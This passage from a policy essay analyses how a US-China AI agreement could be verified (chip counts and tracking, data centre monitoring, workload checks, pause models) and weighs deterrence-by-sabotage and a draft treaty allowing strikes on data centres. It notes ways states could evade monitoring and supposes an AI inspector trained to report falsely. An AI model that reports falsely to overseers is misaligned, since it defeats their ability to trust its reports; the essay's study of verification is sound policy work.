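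*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) gives a more general reason for pessimism. It examines 24 technologies that states have used to arm themselves, assessing how easily outsiders can tell military from civilian uses and how widely each technology is used across the armed forces and the economy. Inspectors need closer access when the uses look alike, and that access reveals more secrets when the technology is widely used. Almost no arms control agreements have covered technologies with both problems, such as cyber weapons and modern drones, and the paper calls this combination the "dead zone". Nuclear technology falls outside it because an inspector at an enrichment plant learns little about the rest of the country's forces.

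They expect military AI to fall in the dead zone, because inspectors would need to read a system's code to know its purpose, and the code might expose other weapons or products. They suggest restricting how states use such technology instead of what they possess. Verifying a ban on AI attacks against hospitals, for example, would not require access to code, though the victim could respond only after the damage.

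The argument that an AI agreement would be hard to verify is strongest against a ban on military uses, because inspectors would have to tell those uses from civilian ones. A limit on all large training runs would avoid this problem by covering both. But inspectors would still have to monitor data centres that serve many kinds of customer, which could still expose secrets.

### Counting and locating chips

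The simplest demand is that each country declare its advanced chips and the data centres that hold them. Officials could already compile this list from company records, and the other side could check it against factory output, sales and satellite images. Showing that the list is complete is much harder. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking chips from the factory rather than searching for secret data centres, partly because developers are learning to train one system across many sites. Even then, the count could miss chips smuggled or stockpiled before the agreement.

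A country that declares its computing power shows a rival how much it has and where to attack it. Better inspection methods cannot remove this danger, as Vaynman points out in *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021). China would also worry that an honest declaration, which would include any chips its companies had obtained in breach of American export controls, could help Washington close those supply routes.

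Chip tracking keeps the list accurate after the first count. Belfield would start by giving every advanced chip a unique number and listing it in a registry, then add records of each transfer and random audits. In a more technical version, the chip reports its own location. Servers around the world send it signals, and it signs each reply with a secret key. Nothing travels faster than light, so if a reply arrives 10 milliseconds after the signal left, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away.

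This method needs no site visits and can reveal only a chip's general location. But anyone who extracts the key can make a different machine answer in the chip's place. Scher and Thiergart thought in 2024 that chips needed better protection against this. IFP, a Washington think tank, still considered on-chip verification immature in 2026. Existing chips would also need an extra processor beside them.

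### Entering and monitoring data centres

On-site inspection requires the least new technology. Inspectors visit a declared data centre, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none leave. Scher and Thiergart wrote that governments could start inspections immediately if they allowed access. IFP agrees that a reliable deal today would probably need intrusive or aggressive measures, such as large-scale inspections or shutting down data centres.

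Counting chips does not show what they are being used for, and checking their use can reveal a lot of other information. Daley warns that a monitor could learn how quickly a country can mobilise its computing power, where its bottlenecks are, which sites do national security work and how a leading company organises its training. The same building may serve ordinary customers, intelligence analysts and the armed forces. American companies would also be reluctant to admit inspectors. OpenAI did not let even the evaluators it had chosen use its staff messaging system, so Chinese inspectors could hardly expect more access.

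Monitoring devices could replace some of these visits. The simplest sit beside the chips and record power use or network traffic. Scher and Thiergart doubt that power readings alone would catch a government trying to disguise its work. They are more hopeful about devices that restrict traffic, because chips that train a model together must keep exchanging large sets of corrections, while a chip that answers a user's question only has to send out text.

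For example, if a model has 100 billion adjustable numbers stored in two bytes each, exchanging all of them once means sending about 200 gigabytes, while a 1,000-word answer takes about six kilobytes. Inspectors could therefore allow 128 chips fast links to each other but only a very slow link to the outside, fast enough for answering questions but too slow for joining a large training run. Scher and Thiergart thought this would need only minor changes to existing equipment and no access to code. Better methods of training over slow links would make this limit less effective.

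A more ambitious device is a secure processor that records samples of a chip's memory and controls which other chips it can connect to. The processor's case could destroy the chip if someone tampered with it. In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought a team could probably design and test one version in under two years.

Two years later, developers are still running pilots. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes the engineering firm's work on a system that taps the network of a rack of Nvidia chips and reruns some of their computations. The startup Lucid Computing is testing devices against a government-funded team that tries to defeat them and publishes its failures as well as its successes. These are the developers' own accounts, and a rack is much easier to monitor than a data centre run by a hostile government.

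A monitoring device that works as promised reveals less about the host than a visiting inspector would. But the host must be sure that the device collects nothing extra, and the monitoring side must be sure that the host has not tampered with it. Vaynman calls the first requirement "demonstrable control" over information. To meet it, the monitoring side may have to reveal how its equipment works, which could help the host cheat.

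### Checking workloads and research

Inspectors check workloads by comparing an operator's log of chip activity with other evidence. They might rerun a sample of the logged work to see whether the results match. The operator then has to show that its chips had no time left for a forbidden run.

Suppose a data centre has 10,000 chips, which provide 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If a forbidden run needs 2 million chip-hours and inspectors have confirmed 6 million hours of permitted work, the remaining 1.2 million are too few for the run. But two such data centres have 2.4 million unexplained hours between them, which would be enough if they trained a model together. Inspectors therefore have to add up the unexplained hours across a whole country, including those at fairly small sites.

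Rerunning work requires the code and data, which are among a company's most valuable secrets, so it would have to happen in a data centre that both governments trusted. Scher and Thiergart call this "a tall order". IFP describes two ways to check compliance without revealing secrets. Automatic spot checks could rerun small samples without showing anyone the contents, or a trusted AI system could read the confidential records, report only whether the operator had kept the agreement, and then erase its memory. Neither method is mature, and each government would wonder whether the other had trained the AI inspector to give false reports.

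Limits on research are the hardest to verify. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 possible measures, including interviews, whistleblower rewards, automated code review and monitoring software on researchers' computers. Some have precedents. The United States has kept resident inspectors at every nuclear power plant since 1978, and its securities regulator has paid whistleblowers more than $2 billion since 2010.

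However, some AI research needs very few chips. Scher cites a finding that developers needed the equivalent of fewer than eight of Nvidia's H100 chips for about half of the innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. He knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster that small. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a cheat would eventually need more chips and become easier to detect. Scher also estimates that only tens of thousands of people can advance frontier AI, few enough to monitor. But AI systems may soon do most of this research, and they are much easier to copy and hide than people.

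Research limits would also reveal the most to inspectors, who would see plans and code before they became products. Scher, who co-wrote a draft treaty to halt the development of superintelligence, guesses that a ban would reduce frontier research to 1% to 10% of its earlier level, though he calls the figure speculative.

### Five questions for each demand

Five questions help to judge whether any of these demands is a reasonable condition for talks. Can the other side meet the demand with existing methods? Can it reverse course if the talks fail? Does the side making the demand accept it too? Would a less intrusive check be enough? Who gains from delay? The first two questions adapt Malhotra's criteria. The answers below are judgements about the technology as of late 2026.

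| Demand | Can the other side meet it now? | Can it reverse course? | Could the demander accept it too? | Would a milder check do? | Who gains from delay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip declarations | Yes | It can stop reporting, but the rival keeps the list | Yes, if both treat military sites alike | Satellite images, for large sites | A side with hidden chips |
| Chip tracking | With a registry, but not reliably by signal | Mostly | Yes, but a chip exporter may exempt itself | Random audits | A side stockpiling untracked chips |
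| On-site inspection | Yes | Inspectors leave with what they have learned | Only with limits at shared and military sites | Cameras and fewer visits | A side building quickly |
| Monitoring devices | Only in pilots | Yes, if it can remove them | Yes, if both can examine the design | Slow outside links, without recording traffic | A side already ahead |
| Workload checks | Not without a data centre both trust | No, once code has leaked | Its companies would resist | Limits on network traffic | A side training a new model |
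| Research limits | Partly | Work can resume, but the lost time is gone | Only if it will stop its own research | Limits on large experiments | A side that needs few chips |

A mutual declaration of commercial data centres is the best verification precondition, and full workload checks are the worst, because no government could provide them today even if it wanted to. A side that demands such checks may not understand the technology, but its motives deserve more suspicion if it keeps the demand after engineers have explained the difficulty.

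Reciprocity is an especially useful test of American demands. Washington could require tracking only on chips that American companies export. That would make export controls easier to enforce, but China would learn nothing about American compute in return.

### The cost of halting first

Delay is especially damaging in AI because compute grows so fast. Suppose two rivals each have 100 units of compute, and each normally multiplies its stock by five every year. One demands that the other stop adding compute for six months before talks begin. If the other complies, the side that made the demand has 100 × √5, or about 224 units, when the talks open, and the other still has 100, a ratio of about 2.2 to 1. If both then grow at the old rate, the ratio stays the same, and the side that complied remains six months behind even if the talks fail.

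If both sides halt, the ratio does not change. A mutual halt therefore passes Malhotra's leverage criterion, while the demand for a one-sided halt fails it. This result depends only weakly on the assumed growth rate. With fourfold growth a year, a one-sided six-month halt would double the gap. A mutual halt still preserves whatever lead one side has, so China would have more reason than the United States to object to it.

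A country that stops training new models but keeps installing chips can make up some of the lost time later. Continued installation is also a problem for a long mutual pause, because each side could use its new chips to cheat.

### A pause with a time limit

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause in which two countries stop developing more capable AI but continue safety research, while their compute keeps doubling every six months. One country starts six months ahead. The other initially gets about 81% of its progress from ideas that spread from the leader. If it cheated while the leader kept to the pause, it would run out of these ideas as it closed the gap, so catching up would take 12 months rather than six.

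The time a secret programme needs to catch up shrinks as chips accumulate. One that started after a year of the pause would need 8.6 months, and one that started after two years would need 5.7. The leader would have that long to discover the cheating and restart its own programme.

Gan then works out how much monitoring would deter a cheat. Each country scores 2.5 if both pause, 3.2 if it advances secretly and the rival fails to respond in time, and 1 if both race. Discovery in time leads to a race, so the cheat then scores only 1. If q is the probability of timely discovery, keeping the agreement is at least as good as cheating when

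2.5 ≥ 1 × q + 3.2 × (1 − q)

This gives a q of about 32%. As the response time shrinks, inspectors must work harder to keep the same chance of discovery, so the burden of monitoring grows. Neither country will accept a burden greater than the 1.5 points it gains from pausing instead of racing. In the main example, the burden reaches that limit after 18.9 months.

| Change to the main example | Last month in which the pause can hold |
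|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Cannot hold at all |
| Both countries do the same safety research and verify it | 25.5 |
| The response takes two months to start | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The countries are equal, and a 12-month lead is decisive | 12.4 |

Gan chose the scores for illustration and says that no evidence guides the values behind them, so these dates are not forecasts. In the model, inspectors never raise a false alarm. Inspection uses resources but reveals no secrets, so the model leaves out the trade-off at the centre of Coe and Vaynman's work. The main example also gives the follower a fixed 12 months to respond to cheating by the leader.

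Gan also assumes that overtaking a paused leader is decisive in itself. In the simulation, the leader restarts on schedule and still reaches the most advanced stage of AI first, so a follower that cared only about getting there first would gain nothing by cheating. When Gan replaces the mild risks in the main example with the much higher ones from the underlying scenario, the pause can hold only between months 6.1 and 10.4. Before month 6.1, the leader would rather let the follower cheat than restart such a dangerous race, so its threat to respond is not credible.

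The model's general trend is more reliable than its dates. If compute keeps growing, each side has less and less time to respond to cheating, even if neither side's AI systems improve. In the model, the response time would stop shrinking if the agreement also froze the stock of chips, so chip counts are more valuable than they might first appear.

### How strict the terms should be

The best argument for strict terms is that a violation may be impossible to reverse. A country that discovers a banned missile can demand its destruction and watch it happen, but a country that discovers a banned AI model cannot know how many copies exist. Daley writes that a system which detects a forbidden training run only after someone has trained and copied the model provides "information, not a warning". Monitoring would have to work during training and include a quick way to challenge suspicious activity.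 Another reason for strict terms is that a compute limit can go out of date. More efficient training methods may produce a dangerous model within the limit, and developers can improve some models without a new training run by giving them more compute when they answer questions.

Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, point out that nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements that independent experts can check, but no comparable measurement can show in advance that an AI system will cause harm. Under the INF Treaty, for instance, inspectors measured neutrons to tell the banned SS-20 missile from the permitted SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Fujimoto and Benz conclude that the time for AI arms control "may not be now". The lack of such a measurement is a good reason to doubt limits defined by what a model can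 do, but it is a less persuasive objection to limits on training, because inspectors can count chips and measure electricity.

Gan's figures show how insisting on near-certain detection can prevent an agreement. At the start of the pause, raising the chance of timely discovery from 32% to 90% would take six times as much monitoring. Each country would lose about 5.2 points to protect a gain of 1.5, so both would refuse and go back to racing, although both prefer the pause. At 32%, however, a government that cheated would succeed about two times in three. A country that thinks a single success would be catastrophic has a fair reason to ask for more monitoring, even if that makes agreement less likely.

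Stricter terms can also lead to demands for even stricter ones. In Daley's account, the inspected side restricts access to protect its secrets, which leaves the inspectors less certain. Domestic opponents then use that uncertainty to demand more access, which makes the inspected side even more afraid of spying. Better technology does not necessarily help. An analyst with a more capable AI system might work out a company's training schedule or chip shortages from data that seemed harmless when the company handed it over. Vaynman argues that new technology makes agreements easier when it lets states see more from outside or limits what inspectors can collect, and harder when it helps states conceal things.

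Even people who dislike broad restrictions have a reason to want good verification. Until inspectors can distinguish dangerous work from harmless work, governments can check compliance only with broad limits. IFP warns that slowing AI development could then become "a euphemism for pausing it".

A government that says verification is not good enough can show it is sincere by funding improvements. IFP estimates that barely 50 people in the world work on the technical side of verification, and that an ideal cluster for testing prototypes might cost tens of millions of dollars. That is a small sum for either government, but failing to spend it is only weak evidence of bad faith, because governments neglect many useful things.

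### Starting small

The two governments could start with terms that expose little and add others as verification methods improve. Daley's agreement could begin as a warning system. Each side would give notice of large training runs, but neither would have to stop them. This would reduce the danger of surprise, but it would appeal to both governments only if neither expected a short lead to bring lasting dominance. Trump's refusal in September to "open it up" while leading suggests he might not be interested.

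Incident warnings expose even less but have a narrower scope. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, quoted by VOA, distinguishes accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks. A government might report an accident but is unlikely to warn of its own attack.

Belfield's staged plan adds an incentive to join, because only countries that accept inspection can import advanced chips. But the burden falls mainly on importers, and Beijing would probably see the plan as the existing export controls with inspections added.

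A more even first stage would have each country declare its ten largest commercial data centres on the same day, then admit inspectors to one of them. If either side stopped there, the other would have lost little. They could then test monitoring devices at those sites, and agree on limits only later. Early stages should burden both sides about equally, which the Baruch Plan did not do. They also need dates. Gan suggests that a long pause could require faster detection over time, or an earlier scheduled restart. Similar provisions could keep a staged agreement from becoming outdated as compute grows.

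Joint research, modeled on the 1988 Joint Verification Experiment, could begin before any of this. IFP recommends using the US-China dialogue to prepare verification measures. It also proposes a contest in which teams run real AI work on small clusters, make mock agreements, and win prizes for cheating undetected or catching a cheat. The results would give negotiators measured detection rates, which the Geneva experts of 1958 largely lacked. The clusters need not contain real secrets, and either side could withdraw without having weakened itself.

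Some results would have to stay private, because a full account of how the teams cheated would help real cheaters. Daley suggests that a panel trusted by both sides could keep the methods secret and publish the conclusions, with their margins of error. He also suggests that the testers agree in advance on which kinds of cheating to test.

Joint research can also make it easy to postpone a decision. Scientists spent two decades developing and testing methods that were later used in the verification system of the 1996 test ban treaty. If compute grows fivefold a year, there would be 25 times as much to monitor after just two years of study. The governments could guard against delay by agreeing at the outset on a date and a detection rate at which the first inspections would begin.

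## Proposals to act against states that refuse an AI agreement

A timetable for inspections can help two willing governments, but not when a state refuses to take part. Under some proposals, governments would respond to such a refusal with force. In 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), called for an international moratorium on frontier AI. According to MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, he wrote that members of the moratorium should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". Two longer proposals from 2025 set out how governments might make such threats and when they might act on them.

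### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that the major powers will end up threatening to sabotage each other's most dangerous AI projects, whether or not anyone plans it. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time.

They argue that superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks, would change the balance of power. A state that built it and kept control might cancel out its rivals' nuclear deterrents, for instance by finding their submarines, while losing control would endanger everyone. Rivals therefore have reason to stop the project whether they expect it to succeed or fail. They also have the means, because the largest data centres are easy to find and hard to protect. Burying one could take three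 to five times as long as building it normally, and could push the total cost into the hundreds of billions of dollars. A government that understands this will expect to lose its project before it is finished, so it will hold back.

Hendrycks and colleagues call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. The possible responses escalate from spying to covert sabotage, open cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centres (which they think are probably unnecessary) and wider hostilities. To keep the stand-off stable, they want the major powers to make these responses clear to each other, agree not to fortify big data centres, and put them far from cities.

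The threat of sabotage would also give states "leverage to demand transparency measures from rivals, such as inspection". The paper dismisses a voluntary moratorium because armed forces want the capabilities it would stop, and "without the threat of force, treaties will be reneged". Its authors deny that they advocate attacks and compare their work to Cold War studies of nuclear deterrence. That fairly describes their aim, but they also go beyond analysis by suggesting that states expand their means of cyberattack.

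### Criticisms and replies

Deterrence works best when both sides know which act will bring a response. *Superintelligence Strategy* refers to "destabilizing" projects but doesn't set a threshold. Hendrycks later gave the example, on X, of thousands of AI systems doing fully automated AI research. The MIRI essay objects that this threshold comes very late, and that a state could approach it in steps too small to justify an attack. Developers cannot reliably predict what their next model will be able to do, and foreign spies know even less.

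Hendrycks expects such a research effort to take months, long enough for rivals to notice and disrupt it. The essay's author thinks it might go too fast for them to do so. Neither estimate is based on experience, since no developer has claimed to have fully automated its research.

*Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (Arnold, 2025) argues that states would find it harder to observe each other's progress than the paper it responds to admits. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) also argues that stability would require each side to see enough of the other's work and be able to sabotage it. Inspections are supposed to provide this visibility, but the MIRI essay finds the reasoning circular, because a state needs inspections to know when to carry out its threat and needs a believable threat to obtain inspections. The state could instead make a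 threat unrelated to dangerous AI, which the essay compares to blackmail.

Sabotage might also fail to stop a project. The essay predicts that it would cause delays, and notes that Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of the machines it could have reached. In the war games the author has seen, American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's projects but both carried on, though the author concedes the sample is small.

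High stakes make this weakness more serious. Suppose, with invented figures, that a government values success at 100 and would lose 20 if sabotage ended its project. On average it gains by going ahead unless sabotage has more than an 83% chance of working. If success would bring world dominance, worth 1,000, that threshold rises to about 98%. A lower chance would deter a cautious government, and the essay accepts that caution might strengthen deterrence.

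*Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that improved security could make covert sabotage and cyberattacks ineffective, leaving states with only the threat of missile strikes, which would be dangerously unstable. Wildeford also doubts that mutual sabotage would work, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, answer that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned a lead in AI into lasting dominance. They expect the impulse to sabotage to exist anyway and want to channel it into something more stable. This is a good reply to anyone who hopes that governments will never think of sabotage, but it does not settle whether the result would be stable. That depends on measures such as agreed escalation ladders and mutual inspection, which require much of the cooperation that the threats were meant to make unnecessary.

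### The draft agreement of November 2025

The MIRI essay recommends a much earlier threshold, based on the chips and data centres that frontier AI needs. Four researchers at the same institute take a similar approach in a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). They propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would halt the advance of general AI, possibly for decades, but concede that the political will for it does not yet exist.

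Members would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and would need approval for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Within 120 days, they would have to place every cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) in declared and monitored facilities. They would also restrict research that makes general AI more capable or compliance harder to verify. In return, they could keep running existing models and buying chips.

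Scher and colleagues think the halt has to reach every country. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both paused without enforcing the halt elsewhere, someone else would probably catch up in a couple of years.

A state that stayed outside the agreement would face pressure to join. Members would normally refuse to sell it AI chips or the equipment to make them, and would need authorisation to sell it most other modern chips. The draft also encourages members to help detect dangerous AI work in such states.

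A member accused of a breach would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. The Executive Council would initially have only two members, the United States and China. If it found a violation, it could order closer monitoring, require the state to give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend "Protective Actions". These include cyber operations, seizing chips and military attacks on AI facilities.

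Under the draft agreement, a state that withdrew would have to give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment, and other states could still take Protective Actions against it. The INF Treaty, by contrast, left a departing state free to build the missiles it had banned. The draft does poorly on Malhotra's leverage criterion because a state that joins cannot easily take back what it has given up.

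### What would justify an attack

The draft allows a member to take Protective Actions if there is "credible evidence" that a state or anyone else is developing, or is about to develop, superintelligence in breach of the limits. It does not define credible evidence, but it presumes that unauthorised AI development above the training limits is aimed at superintelligence, which makes intent easy to establish.

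Those limits are low. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, took about three times the permitted amount of training, and between 50 and 100 models had exceeded the limit by mid-2025. A country outside the coalition could therefore train a similar model and give others grounds for an attack, even if it only wanted a good chatbot. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit as a precaution, because nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it.

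The legal case for acting against states outside the agreement is weak. A treaty does not normally bind a state that has not accepted it, so the draft relies on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the United Nations Charter. That article refers to an armed attack, and many governments would deny that an AI training run is comparable to one.

Protective Actions are meant as a last resort, so except in emergencies, members must first try other measures, such as sanctions or an appeal to the Security Council. A member needs nobody's permission to act, but the Executive Council reviews the action afterwards and can penalise a member that acted without good reason. Baruch wanted to stop any country from vetoing its own punishment. Under this draft, no country can veto a Protective Action, because members can act without a vote. But the Council decides by consensus, so the United States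 or China, the two most powerful members, could block a finding against itself.

### Why a coalition might want a refusal

These terms address a real problem, since few states will stop if another can continue without penalty. A threat can make the demand credible, and the threat of invasion got inspectors back into Iraq. But once a refusal can justify an attack, a government that already wanted to set back a competitor's AI industry or armed forces may hope that the competitor refuses.

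The threat must also come with a credible promise that a state which complies will be safe. The draft makes that promise harder to believe, since it notes that chips gathered in declared sites are "easier to surveil and disable if necessary". This trade-off between transparency and security gives even an honest state a reason to stay out of the agreement.

Belief in extreme danger also makes the evidence harder to judge. A government convinced that superintelligence would kill everyone could defend attacking a data centre on a 5% suspicion, since the damage would be tiny by comparison. A government looking for a pretext could make the same argument.

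### Safeguards against a pretext

Five safeguards would make abuse harder. Both proposals contain parts of them, and the draft agreement contains more.

| Safeguard | Hendrycks and colleagues | Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds published beforehand | A clear ladder of responses, but no fixed threshold for acting | Numerical limits, which officials can change at short notice |
| Shared evidence | Inspections, but no duty to show evidence before acting | Data shared with the United States and China; a public statement need not include evidence |
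| Independent judgement | None | Review after the action, by a council that starts with two members |
| Reciprocal duties | Each superpower is open to sabotage by the other | The same training limits for all members, but unequal powers |
| Time to comply | Lower steps on the ladder give a chance to back down | Five days to explain and milder measures first, except in emergencies |

A numerical limit makes it harder to invent a grievance afterwards. The draft weakens this protection by letting the head of its technical body change the limits immediately when delay would be a security risk. The change lapses after 30 days unless the Council approves it, but during that time a state could become a target for work that was legal when it began. A rule that new limits never apply to training already declared would help, but would reduce safety somewhat.

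Governments have not yet agreed on when an AI incident is serious, which should be easier than agreeing on when to attack. Gomez, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response*, report that no operational criteria exist for deciding when an incident needs international coordination. They propose common criteria that would leave each government free to choose its response.

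Shared evidence matters because false accusations can outnumber correct ones. In another invented example, 5% of large foreign AI projects break the rules. An intelligence agency spots 80% of the violators but also wrongly accuses 10% of the honest projects, so only about 30% of its accusations are correct. If a second agency is equally good and makes its mistakes independently, the accusations on which both agree are correct about 77% of the time. Requiring agreement also lowers the share of violators identified from 80% to 64%. The agencies must have separate sources, because two that rely on the same informant will repeat the same mistake.

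The draft could support such a test, because the United States and China would each check compliance independently and receive everything the technical body collects. But it does not require the two to agree before either acts.

Independent judgement is the most important safeguard missing from both proposals. A panel of engineers could decide whether a site exceeded a training limit, since the question is narrow, provided neither the accuser nor the accused can block its report. The draft's technical body could staff the panel, but the Council appoints and can remove the body's head. Surprise inspections also require consensus in the Council, so Washington or Beijing could block one on its own territory.

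The draft does better on reciprocal duties, because the United States and China would have to stop their own frontier training. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that this gives up the American lead, which a government that only wanted to hold others back would be reluctant to do. But both countries could keep using the powerful models they already had, while a latecomer could not train its own. Under MAIM, reciprocity protects only states that can retaliate.

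Time to comply is useful only if the accused state knows what would satisfy its accuser. The draft forbids using Protective Actions as a pretext for regime change and requires the acting state to publish the conditions under which it will stop. These rules address what happened in Iraq, where the final demand changed from disarmament to Saddam's departure. But the acting state can publish its conditions when the attack begins or later, so the accused state may learn too late what it should have done. The draft also cites the strikes on Iran in June 2025 as a precedent, although Israel began them two days before a scheduled round of talks.

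How much time a coalition can allow depends on how fast a dangerous project could advance. If Hendrycks is right that automated research would take months to produce superintelligence, then giving a state five days to explain itself and 24 hours to admit inspectors would add little risk, and the exception for emergencies could be very narrow. If it might take only days, governments would treat many suspicions as emergencies, and an innocent state might have no chance to clear itself.
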